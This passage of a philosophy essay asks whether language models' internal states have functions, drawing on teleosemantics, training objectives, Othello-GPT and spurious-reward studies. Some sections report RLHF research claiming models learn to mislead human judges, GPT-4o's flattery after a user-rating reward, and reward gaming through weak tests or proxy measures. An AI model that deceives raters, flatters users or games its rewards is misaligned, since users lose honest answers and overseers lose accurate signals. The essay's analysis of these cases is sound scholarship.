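Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine two models with exactly the same internal numbers. The first has had ordinary pre-training and fine-tuning. The second has had no training. Its developers set its numbers at random, as they do before training begins, and happened to get the same ones. Asked for the capital of Poland, both models say "Warsaw". On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, only the first has states about Poland, because the second has no history that would make some of its outputs correct and others incorrect.

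The example adapts the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a human being that appears by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman wouldn't be thinking about anything. Rosa Cao adds that theories based on history fit awkwardly with cognitive science and neuroscience, where researchers freely attribute representations to systems. An engineer examining the two models would find no difference between them and could predict the outputs of both equally well.

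Shea defends the historical view by imagining two monkeys that appear by chance. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. He argues that at first nothing makes the second monkey's reach a mistake, though it seems obviously wrong, because neither way of reaching has yet led to anything. Once the first monkey has eaten a few grapes, reaching accurately helps explain why it is still alive and still reaches that way, and from then on it can succeed or fail. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise say that even a little fine-tuning would start to give the untrained model functions.

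In a second version of the example, the duplicate has had pre-training but no fine-tuning, and again ends up with the first model's numbers by luck. It has whatever functions pre-training can provide, but lacks those the first model got from fine-tuning. By contrast, when a company installs a trained model on a thousand computers, each copy has its numbers because the original had them, so the original's training explains the numbers in every copy.

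The first view takes every language model to be like the untrained duplicate. If a company found the duplicate and used it to answer questions, its states would be about Poland only because people used them that way, and all its standards would be assigned. Anyone who thinks the same is true of the trained model has to explain why its history doesn't matter, when history is what distinguishes a frog's signal from an accidental duplicate of it. They could reject teleosemantics for frogs as well, as Searle does when he says that natural selection supplies no "supposed to". Or they could argue that a language model has the wrong kind of history.

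### Borrowed contact with the world

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, takes the second course. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article cites a preprint from February 2026.) He accepts that training is a real form of selection and asks what it selects for. The world selects for frogs whose signals track flies, because the others go hungry. Training a language model selects for text that people find acceptable. The raters may care about truth, but they read text and score it, and only the score reaches the model. He concludes that the model's history of selection "borrows its world-connection from human raters".

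He also thinks the information is of the wrong kind. The frog's signal stops if the fly leaves, but a model's states about fire come from texts by people who once encountered fires, and putting out a fire doesn't change those states. In his main example, settlers take a language model from Earth to Mars. The meanings of their words soon change, and "outside" comes to mean a place where they would die without a spacesuit. But the model will keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on texts the settlers write on Mars.

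The Mars example shows that a model can be badly out of date, but so can a person. Someone who has been at sea for a year may have false beliefs about who governs their home country, and those beliefs are false because they are still about that country. Cojocariu describes the model as "a map of Earth carried to Mars". Such a map is a poor guide to Mars, but it is still about Earth. He could reply that maps are about places only because people use them that way, but he would then need some reason other than the model's being out of date to think that the same is true of the model.

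It is also not unusual for learning to depend on a standard that someone else provides. Cojocariu says that in biological cases the system that represents things is always the system whose needs drive selection. But the child in Shea's example learned to clap because it made a parent smile, so the parent's reactions determined which claps succeeded. A child can also learn from a parent's corrections that a certain mushroom is poisonous, without ever eating one, and the child's belief is still about the mushroom.

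Cojocariu would say that such a child has already encountered mushrooms, or at least other plants and foods, and that words only become attached to things through such experiences. He holds that experience must come before words, so a system that starts with text can never acquire what it missed. If he is right, changing the selection process wouldn't help. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and the robot's own movements. They think that training preserves some of these models' states because they help the robot bring about certain results in the world. This answers the complaint that training selects only for acceptable text. But Cojocariu doubts that any system trained on large batches of data has the necessary experience, even if it has a camera. His fundamental objection is therefore that language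 models lack experience, and a critic who accepts teleosemantics doesn't have to share it.

His point about raters is stronger when they are mistaken. If all the raters believed that Kraków was the capital of Poland, fine-tuning would strengthen whatever led the model to say so, and nothing in the process would correct the error. A frog's success in catching food, by contrast, doesn't depend on what other frogs believe. At best, raters' approval selects for truth to the extent that they know the truth and reward answers because of it. That is a reason to examine what they reward, but it doesn't show that selection through raters could never give a state a function that depends on the world.

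In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) argues that teleosemantics, like other leading theories, assumes a system already organised to represent things, and so can't explain how such systems first arise. Wu means a demanding kind of representation, in which an error counts as a failure within the system's own organisation and not just for an observer. Selected functions don't guarantee representation of this kind. A frog's signal can be false even if the frog never detects the error, and the same is true of a model's answer. So if the argument from fine-tuning works, it shows that an internal state has failed by a standard set by its own history, but not that the model has made a claim for which it is responsible.

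People can also keep setting standards for a model's outputs after training has given its states functions. Suppose a company takes a model trained to be accurate and, without further training, has it play a bluffing game like the earlier one, in which only false answers succeed. To avoid the right answer reliably, the model probably uses the same state that used to lead it to "Warsaw". If that state wrongly represented Kraków as Poland's capital, the model might answer "Warsaw" and lose, because the state had failed to do what training selected it to do. The company's instruction to bluff changes what counts as a good answer without changing what the state was selected to track.

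## What does training select for: likely text, approval or truth?

Even if training gives a model's internal states functions, it may not be obvious what those functions are. A state that makes "Warsaw" more likely after a question about the capital of Poland may have persisted because "Warsaw" usually follows such questions in writing, because raters liked the answer, or because the answer was true. As long as Warsaw is the capital and nearly everyone knows it, these explanations predict the same behaviour. To choose between them, we need cases in which the likely answer, the answer raters prefer and the true answer differ.

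### What the formulas measure

In pre-training, the software adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

θ (theta) stands for all the model's adjustable internal numbers, and xₜ is the token at position t. The expression beginning with p is the probability that a model with those numbers gives to this token, given the tokens before it. Σ means adding up the logarithms of these probabilities from position 1 to T, and dividing by T gives the average. The minus sign makes the result positive, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative.

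If the model assigned "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and the text continues with "Warsaw", the loss for that token is about 0.1. If the text continues with "Kraków", which the model assigned only 0.05, the loss is about 3. The formula has no term for which city is really the capital, so a false sentence in the training text counts as much as a true one.

In RLHF, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, the software maximises a learned reward while keeping the model reasonably close to its original behaviour. In symbols, it tries to increase

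J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward for that answer. A separate network, the reward model, is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers and calculates r. E is the average over many prompts and answers. The model in training gives possible answers the probabilities π, which depend on θ, and the original model gives them the probabilities π₀. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they become more different. The positive number β determines how heavily D counts against the reward.

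If the model could assign any probabilities, J would be highest when the odds between two answers equalled their original odds multiplied by e^((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and e is about 2.718. Suppose the original model gives "Warsaw" ten times the probability of "Kraków", the rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The odds in favour of "Warsaw" then rise from 10 to 1 to about 74 to 1. Truth doesn't appear in this formula either, and it can affect the result only by affecting r.

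### If Poland moved its capital

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Few people hear about it at first, so most keep writing "Warsaw". A language model that hasn't been retrained also keeps answering "Warsaw". Its answer still succeeds as a prediction of what people write, but it now fails as a statement about Poland.

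Williams uses Shea's theory to decide which standard applies. The theory says that the standard is whatever outcome stabilised the model's habits during training. For a model that has had only pre-training, that outcome was producing likely text. True sentences are often likely, but pre-training would not discourage a false continuation if it were the most likely one. Williams thinks RLHF is different because raters judge what answers mean. He claims that it tends to select against bad answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness", which includes being false.

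Approval is a third standard, besides the two in Williams's example. Suppose developers fine-tune a model after the move, using raters who don't know it happened.

| Standard | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" |
|---|---|---|
| Likely text | succeeds | fails |
| Approval by these raters | succeeds | fails |
| Truth | fails | succeeds |

In this case, RLHF selects for the false answer because the raters reject the true one, "Kraków", which they mistakenly believe is false. Williams's claim therefore can't be right about every answer, because falsity counts against an answer only if it affects what the raters think.

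Williams could reply that he is describing a tendency, and that exceptions don't rule out a function. Actual raters believe that Warsaw is the capital because it is. If Kraków had been the capital all along, atlases would have listed it as such, raters would have preferred "Kraków", and training would have made that answer more probable. So the fact does affect training, though only indirectly, through atlases and raters.

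Approval is always the more immediate cause because, as Cojocariu pointed out, only the raters' score reaches the model. But the more immediate cause doesn't always explain a function better. The immediate cause of a frog's survival is the energy in its cells, and swallowing a fly matters only because it supplies that energy. We can still explain why frogs snap by saying that snapping caught flies.

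I think it matters more whether raters' mistakes follow a pattern. If the mistakes are scattered, with one rater misremembering a capital and another misreading a date, giving true answers is the only general habit that will reliably win approval. But if raters consistently prefer answers that sound confident, agree with them or cite a journal, training will select for those traits.

Even well-informed raters don't guarantee a true answer. In the numerical example above, suppose the raters know about the move, so that "Kraków" gets a reward of 1 and "Warsaw" gets 0. The odds in favour of "Warsaw" fall from 10:1 to about 1.4:1, so the model is still slightly more likely to give the false answer. "Warsaw" keeps its lead because the penalty for drift preserves the original model's habits, not because of truth or approval.

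### Can prediction select for facts?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training might select for states that track the world, even though its loss is defined only over tokens. People can describe the same situation in an enormous number of ways. A model could memorise all these descriptions, or it could track the situation and infer which sentences are likely. Tracking the situation takes far fewer parameters. They also cite a mathematical result by Delétang and colleagues (2024) that minimising next-token loss is equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text. They think that when text comes from an orderly part of the world, the most efficient way to compress it is to represent whatever produced it.

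On this argument, truth can be useful for prediction without being the aim of the whole model. Williams imagines a prompt that suggests its writer knows little geography. To continue it plausibly, a model might start from a country's actual capital and then change its answer to a likely mistake. The internal state that represents the capital would have performed its function, and the output would succeed as a prediction, but the answer would be false.

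The example also raises a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that prediction is the proximate function and describing the world can be the ultimate one. In pre-training it seems to be the other way round, because the model would track the world in order to predict the text. Its states can still be about the world, just as a frog's signal is about flies even though it is only a means to getting fed.

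Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire aims while reading a prompt. Patel and Pavlick gave a model a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes, then asked it for the code for a new word, such as "cyan". The right code depends on the colour the word names. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the model may in effect optimise for this new task as it processes the examples, and so select the activity that suits it. This is the least convincing part of their argument, because the model gets no feedback on its answer and its parameters don't change. On Shea's theory, it is therefore hard to find a past success that explains why any disposition persists.

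### A board that the model never saw

The best-known evidence for the argument from pre-training comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues described in 2023. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move turns over any opposing discs that it traps. The researchers trained the model to predict the next move in transcripts that listed only the squares played, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In one version, the games consisted of random legal moves, so the best the model could do was predict which moves were legal.

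Nanda and colleagues (2023) then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the model. A probe is a small, separate program that learns to read specific information from a model's internal numbers. For each square, a simple probe could identify whether it was empty, held a disc belonging to the player about to move, or held one of the opponent's discs. Probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones worked less well.

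A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. So the researchers also changed the model's internal numbers to turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board, because tracking it allowed the model to predict legal moves during training. A state that represents an opponent's disc as the player's is therefore wrong about the game, however people interpret it.

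The intervention is good evidence that the states affect the model's predictions. The researchers altered the model after training, so the conclusion about the states' history is an inference. It is plausible, though, because it is hard to see what else would have preserved such states. It is less clear how far Othello resembles the rest of the world. The moves and rules completely determine the board position, so a model that tracks the position also summarizes the transcript. No transcript determines in this way which city is the capital of Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case because they have fixed rules and a definite set of pieces and positions.

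Some evidence comes from models trained on ordinary text. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who asked models for capital cities. At certain layers, the model added a list of numbers to its internal state, after which "Warsaw" replaced "Poland". When the researchers added the same list to the state for China, the model tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the list often worked for countries other than the one it came from.

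This suggests that the model uses a relation between its internal states. That relation might match the one between countries and their capitals, or merely the one between words that often appear together. Williams proposes an experiment to find out which, using cases where the two differ. The word "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to match either the facts or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improved its performance more. Improvement would mean predicting text better if the model has had only pre-training, but Williams thinks it would mean giving more true answers if the model has had RLHF.

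*More than Correlation* (2023) reports an experiment that comes close to this. The researchers found internal states that varied with the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed these states away from the values matching a city's real location, the models became worse at naming its country. But, as Williams points out, the researchers didn't run the same test on word patterns. They also scored the answers for truth, whereas on his account the proper standard for these models, which hadn't had RLHF, was likely text.

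### Predicting orbits without learning about gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that predict well have learned the laws behind their data. They simulated planets orbiting suns according to Newton's laws and trained a model on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in solar systems it had never encountered.

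They trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. If the model had already learned to treat orbits as Newton did, a small number of examples should have been enough. But when the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

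The researchers then trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they repeated the search with a comparison model that had direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

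We should expect these results if training selects only for what helps with the task. Kepler predicted planetary positions accurately from the shapes of orbits, without knowing about gravitational force. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so keeping track of that mass, one of the quantities in Newton's formula, would barely have improved the model's predictions. The planet's mass can't explain everything, since the formulas also got the role of distance wrong. But the original training didn't reward the model for getting forces right, so its accurate predictions don't show that any of its states had the function of representing forces.

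Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on 20 million games of Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained the models on a few examples. A model that relies on the board position should give the same label to any two series of moves that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. The same network without training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't helped it to use the board in this task.

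The researchers found that the models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same legal moves. A model trained to reconstruct the whole board often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments, because the two groups tested different things. Nanda and colleagues changed states that a model was using to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues examined how models learn a new task. A state can have a function in one task without being much use in another, just as the signal that guides a frog's tongue might not help the frog count flies. The newer results do suggest that the states may track only the features of the board that affect which moves are legal, rather than the whole board.

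### Approval without truth

In principle, RLHF could teach a model to win approval for false answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) set out to show that this happens under ordinary conditions, without anyone intending it. The researchers fine-tuned models on question answering (QuALITY) and programming (APPS), two tasks whose answers they could check independently. They recruited people to judge the answers and measured how often the answers were correct, how often the judges thought they were, and how often the judges accepted wrong ones. The judges had limited time, typically 3 to 10 minutes. According to the abstract, RLHF made the models better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks.

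In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and made it easy for models to earn rewards without doing the task properly. They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no support for the original claim.

Using the original results as evidence about function also has a problem. In the programming task, according to the critics' longer account, the reward came from a program that checked whether the model's code passed the two easiest tests for each problem. In the question-answering task, it came from reward models, one of which had learned from the preferences of users of a public chatbot website. The recruited judges saw the answers only after training. Even if the models became better at convincing these judges, convincing them can't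 be why training preserved any of the models' habits. It could only be a side effect of something else that earned a reward.

Flattery of users is a more direct example. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. In May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward had weakened the influence of the reward that had kept flattery in check. This was a company's account of its own mistake rather than a controlled experiment, and OpenAI had made several changes at once.

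If the explanation is right, agreeing with users was one of the habits that training selected for. When the model praised a bad business plan, for example, it failed a user who wanted honest advice, but it did what had earned approval in the past. This is a more serious problem for Williams than the mistake made by the raters who hadn't heard about Kraków. That mistake was an accident, so truth was still the best general explanation of what they approved. A consistent preference for agreement gives training something other than truth to select for.

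Training can also select for both truth and approval in the same model. One internal state might persist because it led to correct answers about capital cities, and another because it led to compliments. So a model that flatters people may still have states whose function is to track facts, and its correct answers don't show that all its states have that function.

### Better answers from random rewards

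Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Spurious Rewards* why what a model gets better at can be a misleading guide to what training selected for. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, with a method that normally gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They also tried rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, and tested the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The table shows the gains they originally reported.

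| What earned a reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The commonest answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

With random rewards, a wrong answer was as likely to earn a reward as a right one. The model still became much more accurate, but the correctness of its answers can't explain why training strengthened some of its habits and not others. Rewarding incorrect answers produced an even stranger result, because the model got better at answering correctly, which training was supposed to discourage.

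The training method may be part of the explanation. For each problem, the software collects a group of answers and makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so. If the rewards are random, these changes should cancel out on average. But the method also limits how much a token's probability can rise in one step, which is called clipping. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the limit is 1.2 times the previous probability. A token that starts at 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but one that starts at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which has no effect because no probability can exceed 1. They argue that clipping therefore favours whatever the model was already very likely to do.

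Shao and colleagues think that clipping strengthened a useful behavior Qwen had learned in pre-training. Qwen often worked through problems by writing code, although it could not run it. The share of answers that used this method rose from 65% to more than 90% under spurious rewards. Other models, including Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained little or nothing from the same training, perhaps because they had no useful behavior for it to strengthen.

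Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen had seen the test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a newer test, it couldn't complete any problem word for word. If Qwen had memorised many of the answers, random rewards might just have made it more likely to recall them. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent improvement came from the model getting used to the prompt format, since even before training it scored far better without that format.

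On new arithmetic problems, generated at random to remove the effect of memory, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. The outcome depended heavily on the reward, although the same kind of training had earlier seemed not to depend on it.

Researchers disagree about whether contamination is the main explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and calculate that clipping alone has too small an effect to teach a model anything useful. They propose that a model's strength matters, because random rewards do less damage when most of its answers are already right. By contrast, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the effect in Qwen to shortcuts to memorised answers. *Checking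 the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a more general account. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but the prompt can still lead a model to do something useful, and some random changes will happen to strengthen that behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens. Training had very different effects depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

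On all these explanations, the random rewards drew on abilities the model already had. For questions about function, which explanation is right matters less than the fact that the rewards didn't depend on correctness. Random rewards may have strengthened a habit that leads to correct answers, but not because it leads to them. Pre-training might already have given the habit the function of producing correct answers, but the random rewards didn't.

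The arithmetic experiment is better evidence of selection for correctness because the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the reward. But the original reward measured something slightly different from correctness. Exact answers with many decimal places were so rare that the researchers gave partial credit for close ones, half of it based on the size of the error and half on the error as a proportion of the true value. For one of their problems, whose answer is about 8,586, this formula gives about 0.50 to an answer that is off by 1 and about 0.44 to one that is off by 1,000. Training with this reward favours exact answers most, but it also favours some wrong answers.

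Researchers could test approval against truth in a similar way. They could fine-tune a model using raters who are well informed about most subjects but share a systematic bias, such as overestimating the populations of famous cities. They could then ask the model about cities that never came up in training. If it gave accurate figures for the famous ones, that would be evidence that training had selected for truth despite the raters' mistakes. If it exaggerated them as the raters would, approval would be the better explanation. Fine-tuning with raters who never made mistakes couldn't distinguish the two, because the approved answers would always be true.

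## Can facts, proofs and tests replace the human judge?

If every rater believed that Kraków was the capital of Poland, they would all be wrong, so facts look like a good replacement for human approval. Perhaps a true answer succeeds and a false one fails regardless of what anyone wants. If so, at least one standard for a machine's outputs doesn't come from human purposes.

The fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland doesn't imply that a machine ought to say so. A program that answers every question with "7 is a prime number" never says anything false, but it is useless to someone who asked about Poland. In a bluffing game, a player can lose by answering truthfully. The facts determine whether an answer is true, but something else has to make truth the standard for judging it. Philosophers disagree about whether that something is always a goal.

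### Why should anyone believe the truth?

Philosophers have mostly argued about this with regard to people's beliefs. Epistemic norms are standards for what to believe and how to reason, such as the rule against believing a rumour on the word of a known liar. W. V. Quine called the study of these norms "the technology of truth-seeking". Just as an engineer can tell people who want a bridge how to build one, psychologists and statisticians can tell people who want the truth which methods are likely to reach it. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, asks why truth should be the goal.

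Alvin Goldman analysed "justified" as meaning, roughly, that a belief comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Since "justified" is a term of approval, it seems to follow that such beliefs are good to have. Stephen Stich rejected this appeal to the meanings of words in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He objected that another culture might reason differently and have terms of approval to match. Each culture's methods would then be good in its own terms, which wouldn't help anyone decide which methods to use. The same problem arises when people call a machine's output "correct". Even if the word means "true" and is also a word of praise, that fact about English doesn't explain why a machine should produce true outputs.

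Stich proposed that the best way for a person to reason is the one most likely to achieve what that person values for its own sake. On this view, truth has no special status, and people with different values may need different standards. Kornblith agrees that epistemic norms get their force from what people want. But as *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* summarises his view, he thinks truth matters to anyone who wants anything, so long as they use beliefs to weigh costs and benefits. A gardener who cares only about tomatoes needs to know when the last frost will come. Even someone who would be happier with a few illusions needs accurate beliefs to work out which ones.

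Papineau (1999) also denies that truth has any authority of its own. In his view, people ought to reason in ways that lead to the truth either because truth has moral value in some situations or because they want it.

Thomas Kelly criticised this approach in 2003. He argued that if people's reasons for belief came from their goals, those reasons would vary with their goals in ways that they don't. Suppose someone doesn't want to know how a film ends before seeing it, but a stranger tells them the ending. They now have good reason to believe it, although believing it serves none of their goals and frustrates one. Some philosophers reply that the relevant goals belong to groups rather than individuals. *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts* rejects Kornblith's claim that epistemic norms come from desires but still treats these norms as part of the natural world. So a standard of truth could be natural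 without depending on anyone's desires. It might come from a selected function, like that of the frog's signal for flies.

Suppose a language model tells a user that Kraków is the capital of Poland. On Kornblith's view, the user has a reason to want a different answer, perhaps because she is looking for an embassy. Whether the model also has a reason depends on whether it wants anything and uses beliefs to get it. A pocket calculator clearly doesn't. A program that compares routes and picks the fastest comes closer, because a mistake about a closed bridge will spoil whatever journey it is planning. Kornblith's argument also fits the bluffing game, where a model has to keep track of the true answer to avoid giving it.

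Even if Kelly is right, truth isn't automatically the standard for everything a machine prints, because his argument is about what to believe, not what to say. The filmgoer who has reason to believe the stranger still has no reason to announce the ending to everyone else in the queue. If a model has beliefs, Kelly's standard may apply to them whatever its developers want, but only a request, a rule or a custom would make a true statement the right output.

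A standard can apply to something that has no duty to meet it, just as a wild apple can meet a supermarket's size requirement. *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* examines an argument that some epistemic norms must bind people whatever their goals. It replies that the argument wrongly assumes that only someone bound by epistemic norms can have justified beliefs. If this reply is right, a machine's answer could be true and well supported even if the machine had no obligation to tell the truth.

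### Reward and surprise

Some AI researchers also think that right and wrong require a goal. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training through rewards), argues that language models start in the wrong place because imitating people gives them no goal, and without a goal nothing is better or worse. A model trained on text learns what a person did in a given situation. When it later talks to someone, he says, it gets no feedback about what it should have said, because in this setup "there's no right thing to say".

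Sutton contrasts this with two kinds of learning that do supply a standard. In reinforcement learning, the right action is whichever one gets the reward. In learning to predict events, the system makes a prediction and then compares it with what happens. Patel objects that predicting the next token is also a prediction, and that the model updates when something unexpected happens. Sutton answers that the next token is what the model should output, not what the world will do in response. He also denies that predicting tokens is a real goal, because the predictions don't influence the tokens.

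Sutton's claim is too strong for pre-training, where there is a right token, the one that came next in the text. It is more convincing about what happens afterwards. If a model tells a traveller that the 9:15 train goes to Gdańsk and the train takes her to Łódź, the mistake doesn't change the model unless someone trains it further. The kind of system Sutton wants would adjust in response.

Once a system has predicted rain for tomorrow, the weather determines whether it was right, even if people chose to have it predict rain instead of wind. With reward, somebody or something has to select the standard itself. When Patel asks what the reward should be for a general learning system, Sutton replies, "The reward function is arbitrary." He says that for a chess player it is winning, for a squirrel it might have to do with getting nuts, and for animals in general it is pleasure and the avoidance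 of pain. He would also include a reward for understanding one's environment better. Defining the right action as the one that gets the reward therefore doesn't explain why that reward is the standard. If a parent rewarded a chess program for losing to a child, losing would be the right action under that definition.

Patel also mentions models that solve Olympiad mathematics problems and seem to have the goal of getting them right. Sutton accepts that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but says it is "in some way given that goal". On his account, then, people still choose the standard for mathematical systems.

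Prediction is the better candidate for a standard that people don't supply. A system that learns from events compares its earlier state with what happened and changes if they don't match. On Shea's theory, past outcomes can give a learned disposition its function, so this process could give some of the system's states the function of matching future events. As with pointers and their breeders, that function wouldn't simply be the engineer's purpose, even if she built the system because she wanted forecasts.

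### Rewards from the environment

Sutton developed the alternative with David Silver, who led the work on the game-playing program AlphaZero. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that the usual ratings are "human prejudgement", because an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. A system trained on such ratings cannot discover a better strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the system acts. For example, an expert who scores a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging it, while someone who bakes the cake, eats it and reports whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward.

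A grounded reward isn't necessarily independent of people. Silver and Sutton's examples include carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a material, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. But they also include exam results, which depend on what the examiners asked, and likes, which depend on users' opinions. A model that learns from likes is in much the same position as the version of GPT-4o that learned to flatter users from their thumbs-up ratings.

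The environment contains many quantities that a system could learn to increase, but it doesn't determine which ones the system should increase. A temperature of 30 °C is better or worse than one of 20 °C only if there is something for the temperature to be good or bad for. Silver and Sutton recognise that rewards from the environment might seem to conflict with what users want, and they sketch a way for users to guide the choice. A neural network would take in the system's interactions with the user and the environment and calculate a single number as the reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the number might depend on her heart rate, sleep and step count. If she wanted to learn Spanish, it might be her exam result. Her satisfaction would help adjust the network so that it selected and combined the measurements better.

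They describe this as optimisation on two levels, with the user's feedback at the top and measurements from the environment below. A little human feedback could then direct a lot of learning that no person supervised. This is a plausible way to train a useful assistant, but the user still chooses the standard. Her heart rate is a fact, but it counts towards the reward only because she asked about fitness.

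The user's goal of getting fitter is also the standard for judging the reward. Taking a drug that slows her heart or attaching her step counter to her dog might increase the reward without making her any fitter. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward over time, much as people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games the system. They add that nothing guarantees a perfect result. Even the user's satisfaction is only evidence that she has met her goal, because she can feel pleased with her progress without being any fitter.

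### How a program can give the reward

In mathematics and programming, a program can often do the checking. A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an output without a person judging each case. The most exact kind is a proof checker. Training with one works roughly like this:

1. A person or a program writes a mathematical claim in a formal language, such as Lean, in which every symbol has an exact meaning.
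2. The model writes a possible proof in the same language.
3. The checker examines the proof step by step. It accepts a step only if that step is an axiom or an established theorem, or follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules.
4. If the steps lead to the original claim, the checker accepts the proof and the training software gives a reward of, say, 1. Otherwise the reward is 0.
5. The software adjusts the model to make whatever it did in the rewarded attempts more probable.

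Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, which began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated another hundred million, more than any team of raters could have read, by interacting with a formal proving system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton add that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, which raters might have marked down.

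A proof checker also answers part of Cojocariu's complaint that a language model gets its contact with the world secondhand, from human raters. If all the raters shared a mistaken belief about geometry, they would reward proofs that relied on it. The checker would reject those proofs unless someone had made the mistake an axiom. So if training strengthens a habit because it leads to valid proofs, the habit's success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proofs. A model's improvement isn't enough to establish that this happened, as the experiments with random rewards showed. And the checker works only for facts that follow from axioms, so it can't establish, for example, that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

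For ordinary software, programmers usually rely on a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. The reward is 1 if the code passes every test. This is a weaker check than a proof because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Suppose someone trains a model to write a program for addition, and no test uses a number above 56. A program that computes Kripke's quaddition, which differs from addition only for numbers above 56, will pass every test and earn the full reward. A proof covers all the inputs, but it shows only that the program satisfies the formal claim.

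### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Somebody has to translate a mathematical question into formal language before a checker can be any use. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of prime numbers such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. This is a famously hard question. One way to put the claim is that, however large a number N you choose, there is a prime p greater than N for which p + 2 is also prime. In symbols:

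∀N ∃p (p > N ∧ p is prime ∧ p + 2 is prime)

Here ∀N means "for every number N", ∃p means "there is a number p", and ∧ means "and". Now suppose the translator writes this instead:

∀N ∃p ((p > N ∧ p is prime) → p + 2 is prime)

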